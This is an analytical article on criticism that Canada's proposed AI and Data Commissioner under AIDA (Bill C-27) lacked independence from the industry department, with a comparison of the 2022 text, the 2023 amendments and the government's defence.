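# Criticism of the lack of independence of Canada's proposed AI and Data Commissioner

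## The Commissioner's place in the bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. It was part of Bill C-27, which the federal government introduced in June 2022 and which died in Parliament in January 2025. Under AIDA, the minister in charge of the law could have named an AI and Data Commissioner ("the Commissioner") to help enforce it. The Commissioner would have been an official of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, which also funds and promotes the Canadian AI industry. Committee witnesses, civil society groups and opposition members of Parliament objected that an official in that position could not regulate independently. Whether they were right depends a good deal on who held which power, who could delegate it to whom, and what protection the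 Commissioner would have had against the minister.

### What AIDA would have regulated

AIDA applied to companies that design, develop or run AI systems, or make them available, in interprovincial or international trade. It did not cover federal government institutions or anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. Most of its duties concerned "high-impact" systems. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for Parliament's non-partisan research service, explains that a company had to work out whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, keep records, and publish a plain-language description of the system. It also had to notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. Harm meant physical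 or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant, roughly, unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex.

A company that breached these duties risked a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For separate crimes, such as recklessly releasing a system that caused serious harm, the maximum fine was C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

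The bill did not define a high-impact system. Cabinet was to set the criteria later, by regulation, so the executive would have decided how far the law reached before anyone enforced it.

François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. AIDA was a new part of the bill. The other parts, which would have rewritten private-sector privacy law and set up a tribunal for privacy penalties, largely repeated a bill that had died in 2021. On 24 April 2023 the House of Commons approved the bill in principle, in two votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the Industry Committee). Parliament's official record, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, lists 34 committee meetings on the bill between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024. The bill was still in committee on 6 January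 2025, when the session ended and unpassed government bills died.

### Section 33

The bill as tabled provided for the Commissioner only in section 33, which had two subsections. Under the first, the minister "may designate a senior official" of the minister's own department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, who would "assist the Minister" in administering and enforcing Part 1 of AIDA, which set out companies' duties (wording reproduced in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023). The second allowed the minister to delegate to the Commissioner any power, duty or function under Part 1 except making regulations. The law firm BLG (2022) read the section the same way in the month the bill appeared.

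AIDA used the word "may" for both naming a Commissioner and delegating powers to one. A minister could therefore have complied with the Act without naming a Commissioner, or by naming one and delegating nothing.

The section also did not mention ISED by name. Cabinet could assign AIDA to any minister, and the Minister of Industry would be responsible only if cabinet chose nobody. In principle, cabinet could have chosen the justice minister, which would have made the Commissioner a justice official, but nobody seems to have expected this. ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* said the Commissioner would support the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry by monitoring companies' compliance, ordering third-party audits and sharing information with other regulators. Those are real regulatory tasks, but under section 33 the Commissioner would have had them only if the minister delegated them.

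The section gave the Commissioner no fixed term, no grounds or procedure for removal, no separate budget, and no duty to report to Parliament or the public. The amendments that the government proposed in November 2023 included a yearly public report. These omissions are hard to attribute only to a framework law leaving details for later, because the same bill had whole sections on the composition of the new privacy tribunal and its members' terms and pay. The minister could designate the Commissioner at discretion and could presumably withdraw the designation in the same way, though the person might keep a civil service job.

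### Who held the powers

The table sets out the main powers in the 2022 text, following the accounts by Charland and colleagues and Austin and colleagues.

| Power | Condition for using it | Holder | Could the minister delegate it to the Commissioner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a company's records (ss. 13–14) | None for the basic records; for additional ones, reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output | Minister | Yes |
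| Order an audit at the company's expense (s. 15) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken its duties or an order for records | Minister | Yes |
| Order remedies (s. 16) | An audit report that raised something to fix | Minister | Yes |
| Order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system (s. 17) | Reasonable grounds to believe that there was a serious risk of imminent harm | Minister | Yes |
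| Order a company to publish information (s. 18) | No confidential business information | Minister | Yes |
| Make regulations on records, notices of harm and publication (s. 37) | None | Minister | No |
| Make the other regulations, including the criteria for a high-impact system (s. 36) and the scheme of administrative penalties (s. 29) | None | Cabinet | No |

The bill gave every power to the minister or cabinet. A company whose system had hurt someone would have reported the harm to the minister, who would then have decided whether to ask for the records, whether they justified an audit, what the company had to change afterwards, and whether to tell the public. The minister could have delegated these powers to the Commissioner, but a minister who delegates a power can ordinarily take it back. The bill also left it to later regulations to determine who would impose administrative penalties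 (routine regulatory fines).

The bill included some outside checks. An order had the force of a Federal Court order once the minister filed it there, and only a criminal court could convict a company of an offence. These checks came late in the process, and while they protected companies from a regulator that did too much, they did very little about one that never investigated.

In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) proposed giving the Commissioner the investigative powers in the first two rows directly, while the minister would keep the power to order remedies. Most early criticism, however, concerned the 2022 text.

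### The department's other job

ISED's legal name is the Department of Industry. The Government of Canada's *Department of Industry Act* (1995) gives the minister "the management and direction of the Department", including its senior officials. The minister's nine objectives under the Act include strengthening the national economy, making Canadian industry more competitive abroad, fostering science and technology, and stimulating investment. The minister must "promote, assist and provide support services for" Canadian industry, and may make loans, guarantee debts and give grants to do so. In some cases the minister may also hold stock options that a company granted as a condition of aid.

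ISED does more than promote business. Its ninth objective covers the interests and protection of consumers, and the minister is also responsible for competition, bankruptcy and the accuracy of weights and measures. The department both promoted business and regulated some of it long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. AIDA would have added a regulator for an industry that the same minister was then spending heavily to build up.

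The main vehicle was the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which began in 2017 with $125 million, mostly for research talent. According to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for its minister, the second phase began on 22 June 2022 with more than $443 million. That was six days after AIDA's first reading, and the same minister launched both. This second phase was more commercial than the first:

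- $60 million went to three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, to help businesses adopt and commercialise AI.
- $125 million went to the Global Innovation Clusters, industry-led groups that promote Canadian AI products to business.
- $208 million, over ten years, went to the research organisation CIFAR to attract and keep academic talent.
- $40 million paid for computing capacity and $8.6 million for technical standards.

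Later additions brought the total to about $742 million. ISED reports that the institutes have trained or supported more than 1,800 companies since 2021. AIDA would presumably have regulated some of them. Other money went to individual firms, such as the $15.2 million that ISED's Strategic Innovation Fund put into a project by Coveo, a Canadian company that sells AI software to businesses.

Funding had grown again by September 2024, when AIDA was still in committee and the Prime Minister of Canada promoted a $2.4 billion package from that year's budget. The package included $2 billion for computing power and $5.1 million for the Commissioner's office, about a fifth of one per cent of the total. These figures suggest that the government gave more attention to promoting AI than to regulating it, but the comparison has limits. Supercomputers cost more than inspectors, other bodies ran part of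 the package, and a further $50 million of it went to a new AI safety institute. A small office can also do its work well. Promotion has remained a priority since. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) announced a strategy that aims for an additional $200 billion of economic growth.

### Five tests of independence

People on both sides of this dispute used the word "independent" loosely, and a regulator can be independent in some ways but not others. It helps to ask separately who appoints the regulator, who can remove it, who sets its budget, whom it reports to, and which decisions it can make on its own.

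Canada's Privacy Commissioner is the natural comparison, because the office would have enforced the privacy half of the same bill. Like the Auditor General and the Information Commissioner, the Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament (also called an "agent of Parliament"), who reports to Parliament and not to a minister. Cabinet appoints the commissioner, but under the Privacy Act it must first consult the party leaders and win the approval of both the House of Commons and the Senate. Philippe Dufresne began a seven-year term on 23 June 2022, a week after the government tabled AIDA. Cabinet can end that term early only for cause and at the request of both houses.

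The budget is the weak point in the office's independence, because even an officer of Parliament depends partly on the government for funds. The office's money passes through the government's ordinary spending estimates, which Parliament votes on.

The Privacy Commissioner sends annual reports directly to Parliament, and these can be blunt. Charland and colleagues quote the 2019–2020 report, in which Dufresne's predecessor, Daniel Therrien, wrote that the existing law was "simply not up to protecting our rights in a digital environment". A senior ISED official would probably not publish such criticism of a law that their own minister administered.

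On the fifth test, the Privacy Commissioner decides what to investigate and what to conclude, and no minister can direct the result. But under the private-sector privacy law that Bill C-27 was to replace, those conclusions are only recommendations. The bill would have let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders, such as ordering a company to stop collecting certain data.

The minister would have chosen the AI and Data Commissioner proposed in 2022 from the department's own staff and could presumably have ended the appointment at will. The office would have been funded from the government's budget, answered to the minister, and made only the decisions the minister delegated to it. Yet a Commissioner with full delegated powers could have ordered a company to shut down a dangerous AI system, which is more than the Privacy Commissioner could do under the law in force. Parliament could have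 given the Commissioner many more powers without making the office more independent, because independence depends on who appoints the Commissioner, who can remove them, and who pays for the office.

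## The case against a regulator inside the industry department

Most of the objections to the Commissioner's position date from September 2023 to March 2024, and the government proposed large changes to AIDA during that period. On 28 November 2023, Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, was still asking when the minister's amendments would arrive, according to the official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). The amendments came out the next day, so critics who spoke before then were addressing the 2022 text. Later critics could have read the amendments, though some still described the old version.

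The amendments gave the Commissioner some powers directly, but the minister would still have chosen the Commissioner from the department's own officials. The objection to placing the office inside the department therefore applies to both the original and amended versions.

### Promoting AI and regulating it

The simplest complaint was that one minister should not both promote an industry and regulate it. On 25 September 2023, 19 organisations and 26 individuals made this complaint in an open letter to the minister, OpenMedia's *Joint Letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. The signatories included the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Amnesty International's two Canadian sections and many academics who study technology law. They thought it "inappropriate" for AI regulation to fall completely to ISED, "whose mandate is to support the economic development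 of the AI industry". They wrote that placing the Commissioner there made oversight even less independent.

That description leaves out ISED's duties to consumers, but AIDA would have combined the two roles. The signatories still had to show that combining them does harm. They relied on guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which warned in 2014 that giving a regulator both jobs "can reduce the regulator's effectiveness in one or both functions". The guidance describes only a risk, and it applies to both roles, so a department that has to discipline AI companies might also get worse at helping them.

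Brad Vis, another Conservative MP, raised the same conflict in early February 2024, after the amendments. In a question about section 33, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he worried that the department's economic aims could clash with protecting people from online harms. He asked the witnesses whether the Commissioner should report to Parliament instead. Vis also doubted that the government had the "intellectual capacity" to regulate AI, but that is a separate problem, because an officer of Parliament would have had to hire from the same small pool of experts.

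Yoshua Bengio testified at about the same time. He had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and was then scientific director of Mila, the Montreal institute that ISED's AI strategy helps to fund, so he can hardly have objected to promoting AI itself. He told the committee that ISED "has an innovation mission" focused on economic growth through technology, while governing AI also involves harms, national security and foreign affairs. He thought it would be healthier not to put the regulator under any single ministry, but said he did not know how to do that well.

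Bengio's version is different from the joint letter's, and I think easier to defend.

He accused ISED of seeing only part of the problem, not of favouring companies. By his reasoning, moving the Commissioner to the justice department would not have helped much either.

Early plans for the office combined regulation with promoting innovation. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, published in the *Canadian Bar Review*, University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) traces the office to the prime minister's 2019 instructions to the industry minister, which mentioned a new "Data Commissioner". The 2021 budget funded the post, whose holder was expected both to help protect personal data and "to encourage innovation in the digital marketplace". AIDA dropped the second task and limited the Commissioner to administration and enforcement. Under the bill, the conflict between the two roles therefore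 lay in the minister's job, and it would have reached the Commissioner only through the minister's influence.

### Regulatory capture

In December 2023, shortly after the amendments came out, Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, warned the Industry Committee at meeting 102 of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. She said AIDA was "prone to regulatory capture" because it concentrated power in ISED and its minister, with no independent oversight. She compared ISED to nuclear agencies that had both promoted and regulated their industry, and predicted that the arrangement would "inevitably favour commercial interests".

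She described a way this could happen, though "inevitably" is too strong. Governments, including Canada's, met at AI summits such as the one at Bletchley Park in Britain and announced collaborations with leading firms. A department that depends on those firms for its successes might hesitate to punish them. At the same meeting, an MP counted 216 consultations with big business and 28 with academics among the roughly 300 that the minister said had followed the bill's tabling. About a week later, on 14 December, civil society groups complained to the committee in OpenMedia's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023) that ISED had run a heavily biased process.

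Those numbers are evidence of whom the department heard from while it was developing the law. They are much weaker evidence about enforcement, because companies facing a new law naturally ask for meetings. Business also disliked the bill. Hemmadi (2023), in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work*, reported that startup and corporate executives thought its reliance on later regulations created uncertainty and could stifle innovation.

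Moving a regulator out of a department does not protect it from capture. At meeting 94, before the amendments, Yuka Sai of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, predicted a "soon-to-be captured review board". She was referring to the proposed privacy tribunal, which would have had its own members and fixed terms. If she was right, a separate AI regulator could also have been captured. Independence would have stopped a minister from quietly telling the Commissioner to go easy on a company, but the Commissioner's staff could still have relied on companies for technical knowledge or hoped to work for them later.

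### Do regulators with two jobs enforce less?

The critics offered little evidence on this. They relied on the OECD's principle and Brandusescu's comparison with nuclear agencies, but none of them compared how often regulators inside and outside promotional departments investigate or punish companies. However, committee witnesses usually had five minutes for an opening statement, and the proposed Commissioner had no record to criticise.

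Brandusescu did not name the nuclear agencies she had in mind, but there are some good candidates. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the industry ministry until after the 2011 Fukushima accident. These cases make the worry reasonable, but they are famous because things went wrong, so we cannot use them to judge how often such arrangements work tolerably well.

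Jim Balsillie, the former BlackBerry executive who founded the Centre for Digital Rights, objected in testimony to the committee that the promoter of AI would also be its regulator. He noted that the Competition Bureau, a law enforcement agency tied to ISED, was itself seeking more independence. This suggests that the bureau found its position confining, though it does not establish that the bureau had let companies off.

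Scassa's article gives a more concrete Canadian example of a law going unused. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law gave people a right to sue, but 12 years later the right still had no effect because the government had not drafted the necessary regulations. AIDA left even more to regulations. The case illustrates how an executive can weaken a law by doing nothing, but Scassa did not blame it on a dual mandate, and an independent Commissioner could not have fixed it without the power to make regulations.

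### Dependence in law

The argument from the Commissioner's legal position is much less speculative. Scassa concluded that the Commissioner in the 2022 text "has no independence" and would "lack security of tenure". She pointed out that other federal commissioners have their own agencies and get their powers from statute. AIDA also allowed the minister to set up an advisory committee, which Scassa thought might add "a gloss of independent input". But the bill did not specify the committee's membership, set a term for its chair or require it to report, and the minister could decide whether to publish its advice.

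Scassa had a further reason for wanting a proper regulator. The government called its approach "agile", meaning that the rules could keep up with the technology. Scassa argued that agility comes mostly from regulators who experiment, for example with "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision. Britain's Information Commissioner runs one for privacy. AIDA made the rules easier to change but did not create an established body that could learn from applying them. On this view, a separate regulator might also have been more competent, a benefit the other critics rarely mentioned.

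Several witnesses criticized the Commissioner's legal dependence on the minister. Before the amendments, Andrey, managing director of the Dais, a Toronto think tank, told the committee that the minister would have "competing roles" and that the Commissioner should ideally be a parliamentary appointment. The journalist Erica Ifill told the Industry Committee on 5 December 2023 that the Commissioner could not make "independent public-facing decisions" because the office's powers depended on the minister's discretion. The investigative powers in the amendments had already made her description partly out of date.

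Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, acknowledged that the amendments added investigative powers but called them "far from enough", since the minister would still appoint the Commissioner, who would serve at the minister's discretion. The text of the amended section 33 supports her criticism. Under that section, the minister still "may" designate an official, with no duty to do so. The minister would also exercise the Commissioner's powers if nobody held the post, and so could have kept the new powers by leaving it empty.

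Tessono added that this lack of independence "creates a weak regulatory environment". This is another prediction, and a determined official with a supportive minister can enforce a law vigorously. The legal objection, however, does not depend on a particular minister behaving badly. A person harmed by an AI system, or a company whose competitor had escaped an audit, would have had no legal assurance that the decision not to investigate or audit was the Commissioner's own.

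### Public trust

Some critics thought the arrangement would fail even if the Commissioner behaved impeccably, because the public would not trust it. The OECD guidance quoted in the joint letter also warned that a dual mandate can fail to inspire public confidence. On 1 March 2024, three organisations and six individuals proposed changes to the bill in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024). They predicted "near-zero public confidence" in a Commissioner who reported to the minister responsible for growing the AI industry, and wrote that the amendments already proposed "fail completely to tackle this fundamental problem".

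They cited no survey for the "near-zero" claim, and many Canadians would probably never have learned which department employed the Commissioner. The claim is more convincing for organised groups, which a regulator relies on for complaints and evidence. On 24 April 2024, a coalition of such groups told the minister in ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) that its concerns about AIDA had "only increased".

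Sai, speaking for the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, which had signed the joint letter, told the committee that AIDA "denies independent oversight". Of the privacy half of the bill, she said that consumers would not know to question how government and industry shared their data until problems emerged. The same is true of many AI systems. Someone turned down for a job may never learn that an algorithm played a part, and so has to rely on a regulator they can trust to investigate.

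The Assembly of First Nations, which advocates for more than 600 First Nations, had the most specific grounds for distrust. Assembly of First Nations' *Bill C-27* (2023), a brief dated October 2023, before the amendments, called the Commissioner "insufficiently independent from the Minister". The Assembly wrote that Canada habitually put commercial interests ahead of First Nations rights, so a Commissioner who reported to the industry minister was "cold comfort". It cited racial profiling by banks, police and health services, government surveillance of First Nations, and the police's role in taking children to residential schools. Most of this history concerns parts of the state other than ISED, but it explains why the Assembly would not rely on an official's good intentions.

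An officer of Parliament would not have satisfied the Assembly either, because it cared about whose institution the regulator was as well as its independence from the minister. It wanted an independent Commissioner who respected First Nations' right to govern themselves. Elsewhere in the same brief, it objected to the Privacy Commissioner's authority over First Nations governments, even though that office is independent of ministers. One possibility it raised was a First Nations privacy commissioner who would report to First Nations.

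### A business lawyer's objection

Barry Sookman, senior counsel at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, also attacked the Commissioner's lack of accountability, but for nearly the opposite reason. He appeared in a personal capacity on 28 November 2023 and published his opening remarks the next day as *AIDA* (Sookman, 2023). He warned of "a bloated and unaccountable bureaucracy within ISED" that would make the rules and enforce them through a Commissioner who, unlike the Privacy Commissioner, would not answer to Parliament. He said the Commissioner could shut down businesses and impose penalties without any express oversight by the courts.

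Sookman somewhat overstated the Commissioner's position under the 2022 text, which gave the office only the powers the minister delegated. Companies could presumably also have used the general law to ask the Federal Court to review an order, though AIDA itself gave them no right of appeal. Sookman worried about a regulator that did too much, and wanted Parliament to control the rules, courts to check the decisions, and existing regulators to do most of the regulating. Tessono and the signatories of the joint letter feared a regulator that did too little, and wanted to make the Commissioner independent of the minister and give the office more powers.

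Most of the other critics treated the Privacy Commissioner as the model, but Sookman complained at the same hearing that the bill would give that office very broad powers with hardly any procedural protection for companies. Making the AI and Data Commissioner equally independent would have answered only part of his objection and might have strengthened the rest.

Other business lawyers were closer to the civil society position. David Young and Alexander Jarvie both supported independence from the minister when Brian Masse, a New Democratic MP, asked about a Commissioner similar to the Auditor General. So the objection did not come only from people who wanted to restrain the industry.

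Bianca Wylie, a partner at the consultancy Digital Public, took a position close to Sookman's preference for existing regulators, though she is on the other side politically. She testified alongside Brandusescu, after the amendments. When an MP asked whether an AI commissioner should follow the Privacy Commissioner's model, she said she did not want an AI commissioner at all. She argued that few people have the time and energy to file a complaint with the Privacy Commissioner, and that the ministers already responsible for cars, forestry or the environment should deal with AI in those fields. Her argument also challenges the view that independence would have been enough, because the public can find an independent office just as hard to use.

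Sookman remained critical after the amendments, writing in a June 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, that they did nothing to make the Commissioner independent from ISED. He also argued that ISED lacked the knowledge and staff to regulate AI across the whole economy. Health Canada already understood medical devices, the federal banking regulator understood banks, and human rights commissions understood discrimination. He thought that if these bodies lacked AI expertise, the government should build it there.

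Sookman appeared before the same committee again in 2026, after AIDA had died. In *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman, 2026), he again advised against giving authority over AI to a single department, though he allowed that one could coordinate the others. He also rejected the idea that Canadians would adopt AI only if regulation gave them confidence in it, since adoption had sped up while Canada had no federal AI law. That is a fair reply to anyone who defends regulation as a way to boost adoption, but it does not answer the Assembly of First Nations or the consumer advocates. They were asking whether people could trust the regulator, and people often use products whose regulators they do not trust.

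## The government's answer and how far it met the objection

ISED first responded before most of these critics spoke. On 13 March 2023, it published a "companion document" explaining how it meant AIDA to work, as Deeth Williams Wall reported in *Government of Canada publishes a companion document to artificial intelligence and data*. Eight months later, the minister proposed amendments that went much further. The government's defence has real weaknesses, but parts of it are stronger than the critics acknowledged.

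### The companion document

In the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, archived by AGORA, ISED wrote that creating the Commissioner's post in law would separate its functions from the department's other activities and let the Commissioner "build a centre of expertise in AI regulation". The Commissioner would enforce the Act, help other regulators deal with AI, and study AI's wider effects on society. At first the office would only educate and assist companies. It would begin enforcement once they had had time to adjust.

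ISED also argued that, because AI was changing quickly, enforcement decisions would affect policy, so the two functions would need to work closely together in the early years "under the direction of the Minister". This is a serious argument, because if auditors kept finding that companies could not tell whether the law covered their products, the people drafting the regulations ought to hear about it quickly.

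The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the promise of separation. An office can have its own staff and expertise and still do what the minister wants. The phrase "in the early years" suggests the arrangement might have been temporary, but neither the bill nor the later amendments set an end date.

The companion document also stressed that the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, not the minister, would decide whom to prosecute. The minister could only refer cases to it. This would have protected companies from a vindictive minister, but it would have done less to stop a minister from shielding a favoured company by not referring its case.

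Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. On independence, he was right at least about the law, because the document had no legal force and section 33, as tabled, did not make the Commissioner independent.

### What the amendments moved

In a letter to the Industry Committee on 3 October 2023, ISED's minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered to strengthen and clarify the Commissioner's role. He sent the full wording on 28 November, with a guide to the amendments as Annex B. In the guide, ISED (2023) acknowledged that some people saw a conflict of interest between enforcement and the department's economic development priorities, which it attributed to the bill giving enforcement powers to the minister. The amendments would therefore move some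 of those powers to the Commissioner, who "would still sit within ISED" but would carry out "key statutory functions independently".

| Power | 2022 text | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents (ss. 13–14) | Minister | Commissioner |
| Order a company to audit itself or hire an auditor (s. 15) | Minister | Commissioner |
| Conduct an audit directly, enter business premises, copy data and test systems (s. 15) | Nobody | Commissioner |
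| Receive companies' reports of harm | Minister | Commissioner |
| Share information with other regulators (s. 26) | Minister | Commissioner, with more regulators on the list |
| Publish a yearly report on enforcement (s. 35.1) | Nobody | Commissioner |
| Order a company to fix a problem (s. 16) | Minister | Minister |
| Order a company to stop using or offering a dangerous system (s. 17) | Minister | Minister |
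| Order a company to publish information, or publicise its breach of the Act (ss. 18 and 27) | Minister | Minister |
| Decide which uses of AI are high-impact | Cabinet, by regulation | Seven classes listed in the Act, which cabinet could change by regulation |

This is a form of functional separation, in which a regulator stays inside a department but exercises some powers without the minister's direction. The change was significant because, under the 2022 text, a minister could have delegated the audit power to the Commissioner and later taken it back. Under the amendments, Parliament would have given the Commissioner that power directly, and a minister could have regained it only through a new law or if the Commissioner's post was vacant.

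Canadian courts also expect officials to exercise their statutory discretion personally. In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a Quebec premier who had the province's liquor commission cancel a restaurant owner's licence. A minister who told the Commissioner to drop an investigation would probably have been acting unlawfully, though someone would have had to find out and challenge it in court.

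The Commissioner could also have made orders for documents or audits enforceable by filing them in the Federal Court, without going through the minister. A company that refused to hand over a document could therefore have faced enforcement even if the minister preferred not to act.

The amendments also broadened the rules on sharing information. The 2022 text let the minister pass information to another regulator only with reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken, or was likely to break, a law that regulator enforced. The amendments required only that the information might be relevant to the other regulator's work. They added the banking regulator and the health and transport ministers to the list of recipients, and most of the listed bodies could send information back. ISED wanted the Commissioner to be a "central hub" for AI regulation.

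The amendments seem to have narrowed the power to investigate in one respect. The 2022 text let the minister demand a company's detailed records if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output. Under the amendments, the Commissioner could freely demand only the company's accountability framework (its written account of who manages the risks and how) and its assessment of whether the Act covered its system, with the relevant information. To get the rest, the Commissioner would apparently have needed grounds to suspect a breach and would have had to open an audit. This could have mattered because a system can do harm without its maker breaking any rule.

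### An audit at the minister's request

The new section 15.1 allowed the minister to ask the Commissioner to conduct an audit.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and newspapers report that it marks down women. Hiring is one of the seven high-impact classes, so AIDA applies. The minister asks for an audit. The Commissioner must decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the company has broken the Act or is likely to, and can order the company to hand over its accountability framework before deciding. If the newspapers misunderstood the software and there are no such grounds, the Commissioner must refuse and give the minister written reasons, so a minister could not have used the audit power to harass a company.

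If the minister requests an audit and there are reasonable grounds for it, the Commissioner must conduct it. Without a request, the Commissioner "may" conduct one but could decide that other cases matter more. The minister's request therefore overrides the Commissioner's priorities, and a minister could in theory have taken up a small office's whole year with requests. But each request would have needed reasonable grounds, and section 15.1 gives the minister no right to ask the Commissioner to leave a company alone.

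Suppose the auditors enter the company's offices, copy its data and run the software on test applications. They find that the software ranks women lower without justification and that the company never took the required steps against bias. The Commissioner gives the company a copy of the audit report.

At this point the Commissioner could do little more than recommend changes to the company's accountability framework, which the company could ignore. Only the minister could order the company to fix the software, or to withdraw it if no fix was possible. The amendments did not require the minister to act on the report or to explain a decision not to, although the Commissioner would have had to give the minister written reasons for refusing an audit.

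If ISED had also funded this company, the minister would have had to choose between ordering an expensive repair and protecting a project the department had paid for. This is the conflict the critics described. The amendments removed it from the decision to investigate but not from the decision to order the repair, which would have cost the company most.

The one partial exception was that the amendments required a company running a high-impact or general-purpose system to investigate any reasonable suspicion that the system had caused serious harm. If the system had caused such harm, the company had to report to the Commissioner and stop using the system until better safeguards were in place. These duties applied without an order from anyone, but they depended on the company judging its own product honestly.

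### What the amendments left alone

The English motion to amend section 33 deleted lines 11 and 12 of page 97 of the bill without reproducing them. ISED's French version of the motion ends the sentence at the Commissioner's title, so the deleted words must be the ones that followed the title in the 2022 text and made it the Commissioner's role to "assist the Minister".

The Commissioner's role would no longer have been defined as assisting the minister. A new subsection would instead have required the Commissioner to "administer and enforce" Part 1 of AIDA, taking account of the nature and size of the businesses it covered. This supports the government's claim that it wanted the Commissioner to act independently.

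The rest of section 33 was less encouraging because it kept the minister's power to delegate, as the comparison by Austin and colleagues shows. A minister who wanted a strong Commissioner could have handed over the power to order remedies as well, but the next minister could have reversed the delegation.

The rule that let the minister stand in for an absent or missing Commissioner was also hard to reconcile with section 15.1. During a vacancy, the minister would have had to request audits from himself and send himself the reasons for any refusal. Such a rule is ordinary for a short illness but much odder for a vacancy, and the amendments set no limit on how long a vacancy could last.

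Section 15 let the Commissioner delegate the conduct of an audit, including entering premises and copying data, to any employee of the minister's department. The Commissioner could not have done every audit alone, and this delegation did not include the power to decide whether there were grounds for one. But the text did not require the employee to belong to the Commissioner's office, so someone who worked on AI funding could lawfully have audited an AI company as well.

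The guide described more separation than the motions would have put into law. In Annex B, ISED described a centre of expertise "structurally separated from other activities at ISED" and said that the amendments would entrench the Commissioner's clarified role in statute. The motions defined the role and the powers, but they did not create a separate office, give it its own staff or budget, or put any barrier between its employees and the people who funded AI companies. ISED could have done all this by internal policy, and perhaps would have, but a later minister could have undone it just as easily.

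### The five tests again

The amendments met the objection best by letting the Commissioner make some decisions alone. The Commissioner would have decided whether to open an investigation, how to conduct it and whether to share the results with other regulators.

Reporting also improved. The Commissioner had to publish a report on enforcement online before 1 July each year, and the text did not require the minister's approval. This was a weaker requirement than a report to Parliament, and only the minister could publicise a particular company's breach. Still, the Commissioner could have reported, for example, that the office had found problems in twelve audits and that the minister had ordered remedies after two, which would have helped opposition MPs decide what to ask the minister.

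Nothing changed on appointment, removal or budget.

These three gaps weaken the two improvements, because a Commissioner can use independent powers only while holding the job. A Commissioner could lawfully have refused the minister's request for an audit, but the minister could then have designated somebody else. Doing so would have damaged the minister politically, especially if the written refusal had reached a parliamentary committee. But a sensible Commissioner would have foreseen the risk of being replaced and might never have written the refusal.

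### The case for a regulator inside a department

The usual argument for keeping a regulator in a department is that a minister answers for it in Parliament. If the Commissioner had done a poor job, MPs could have questioned the minister, who could not have blamed an agency beyond the government's control. In an exchange about competition law on openparliament.ca, an MP said that a commissioner's office inside ISED was not independent but was accountable to MPs, whose committees had called the commissioner before them. The MP admitted that committees are "not always the best at" this kind of oversight.

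Ministerial accountability works best for decisions that people can see. MPs can more easily criticize a minister for shutting down a popular product than for not issuing an order after an audit they never heard of. The yearly report would have helped with this, so the amendments strengthened the government's argument.

The other main reason was shared expertise, which had some support among the committee's witnesses. Todd Bailey, who testified at meeting 106, after the amendments, thought ISED was a sensible place for the Commissioner: "It's technology, so it makes sense that this is the place". He compared the Privacy Commissioner to a police officer and saw the new post as a different role. According to his testimony on openparliament.ca, he wanted a "quarterback" who could see how AI affected the whole government and help coordinate the response.

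That describes part of the amended job well. The Commissioner could have made arrangements to help nine other regulators and ministers, and a coordinator like this needs little protection from the minister. But the Commissioner would also have been able to enter a company's offices, copy its files and test its products, and Bailey's comparison to a police officer fits that part of the job better.

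In its *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), the Canadian Bankers Association welcomed the clearer role for the Commissioner but remained concerned about the lack of independence from the minister. Its members would have had to obey AIDA, so it had no obvious reason to want a stricter regulator. It argued against having one office make and enforce policy, because officials might then enforce what they had intended the rules to mean, "rather than an impartial interpretation of the policy itself". It also regretted that AIDA had no tribunal like the one in the privacy half of the bill.

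ISED and the bankers were both describing the closeness between policymaking and enforcement. It helps officials improve the rules but makes them worse judges of whether a company has broken the rules as written. The government could have kept most of the benefit by letting enforcement staff advise the policy team without letting that team or the minister decide cases. The amendments did this for investigations, but ISED never adequately explained why the early years of a new technology required the minister to decide remedies.

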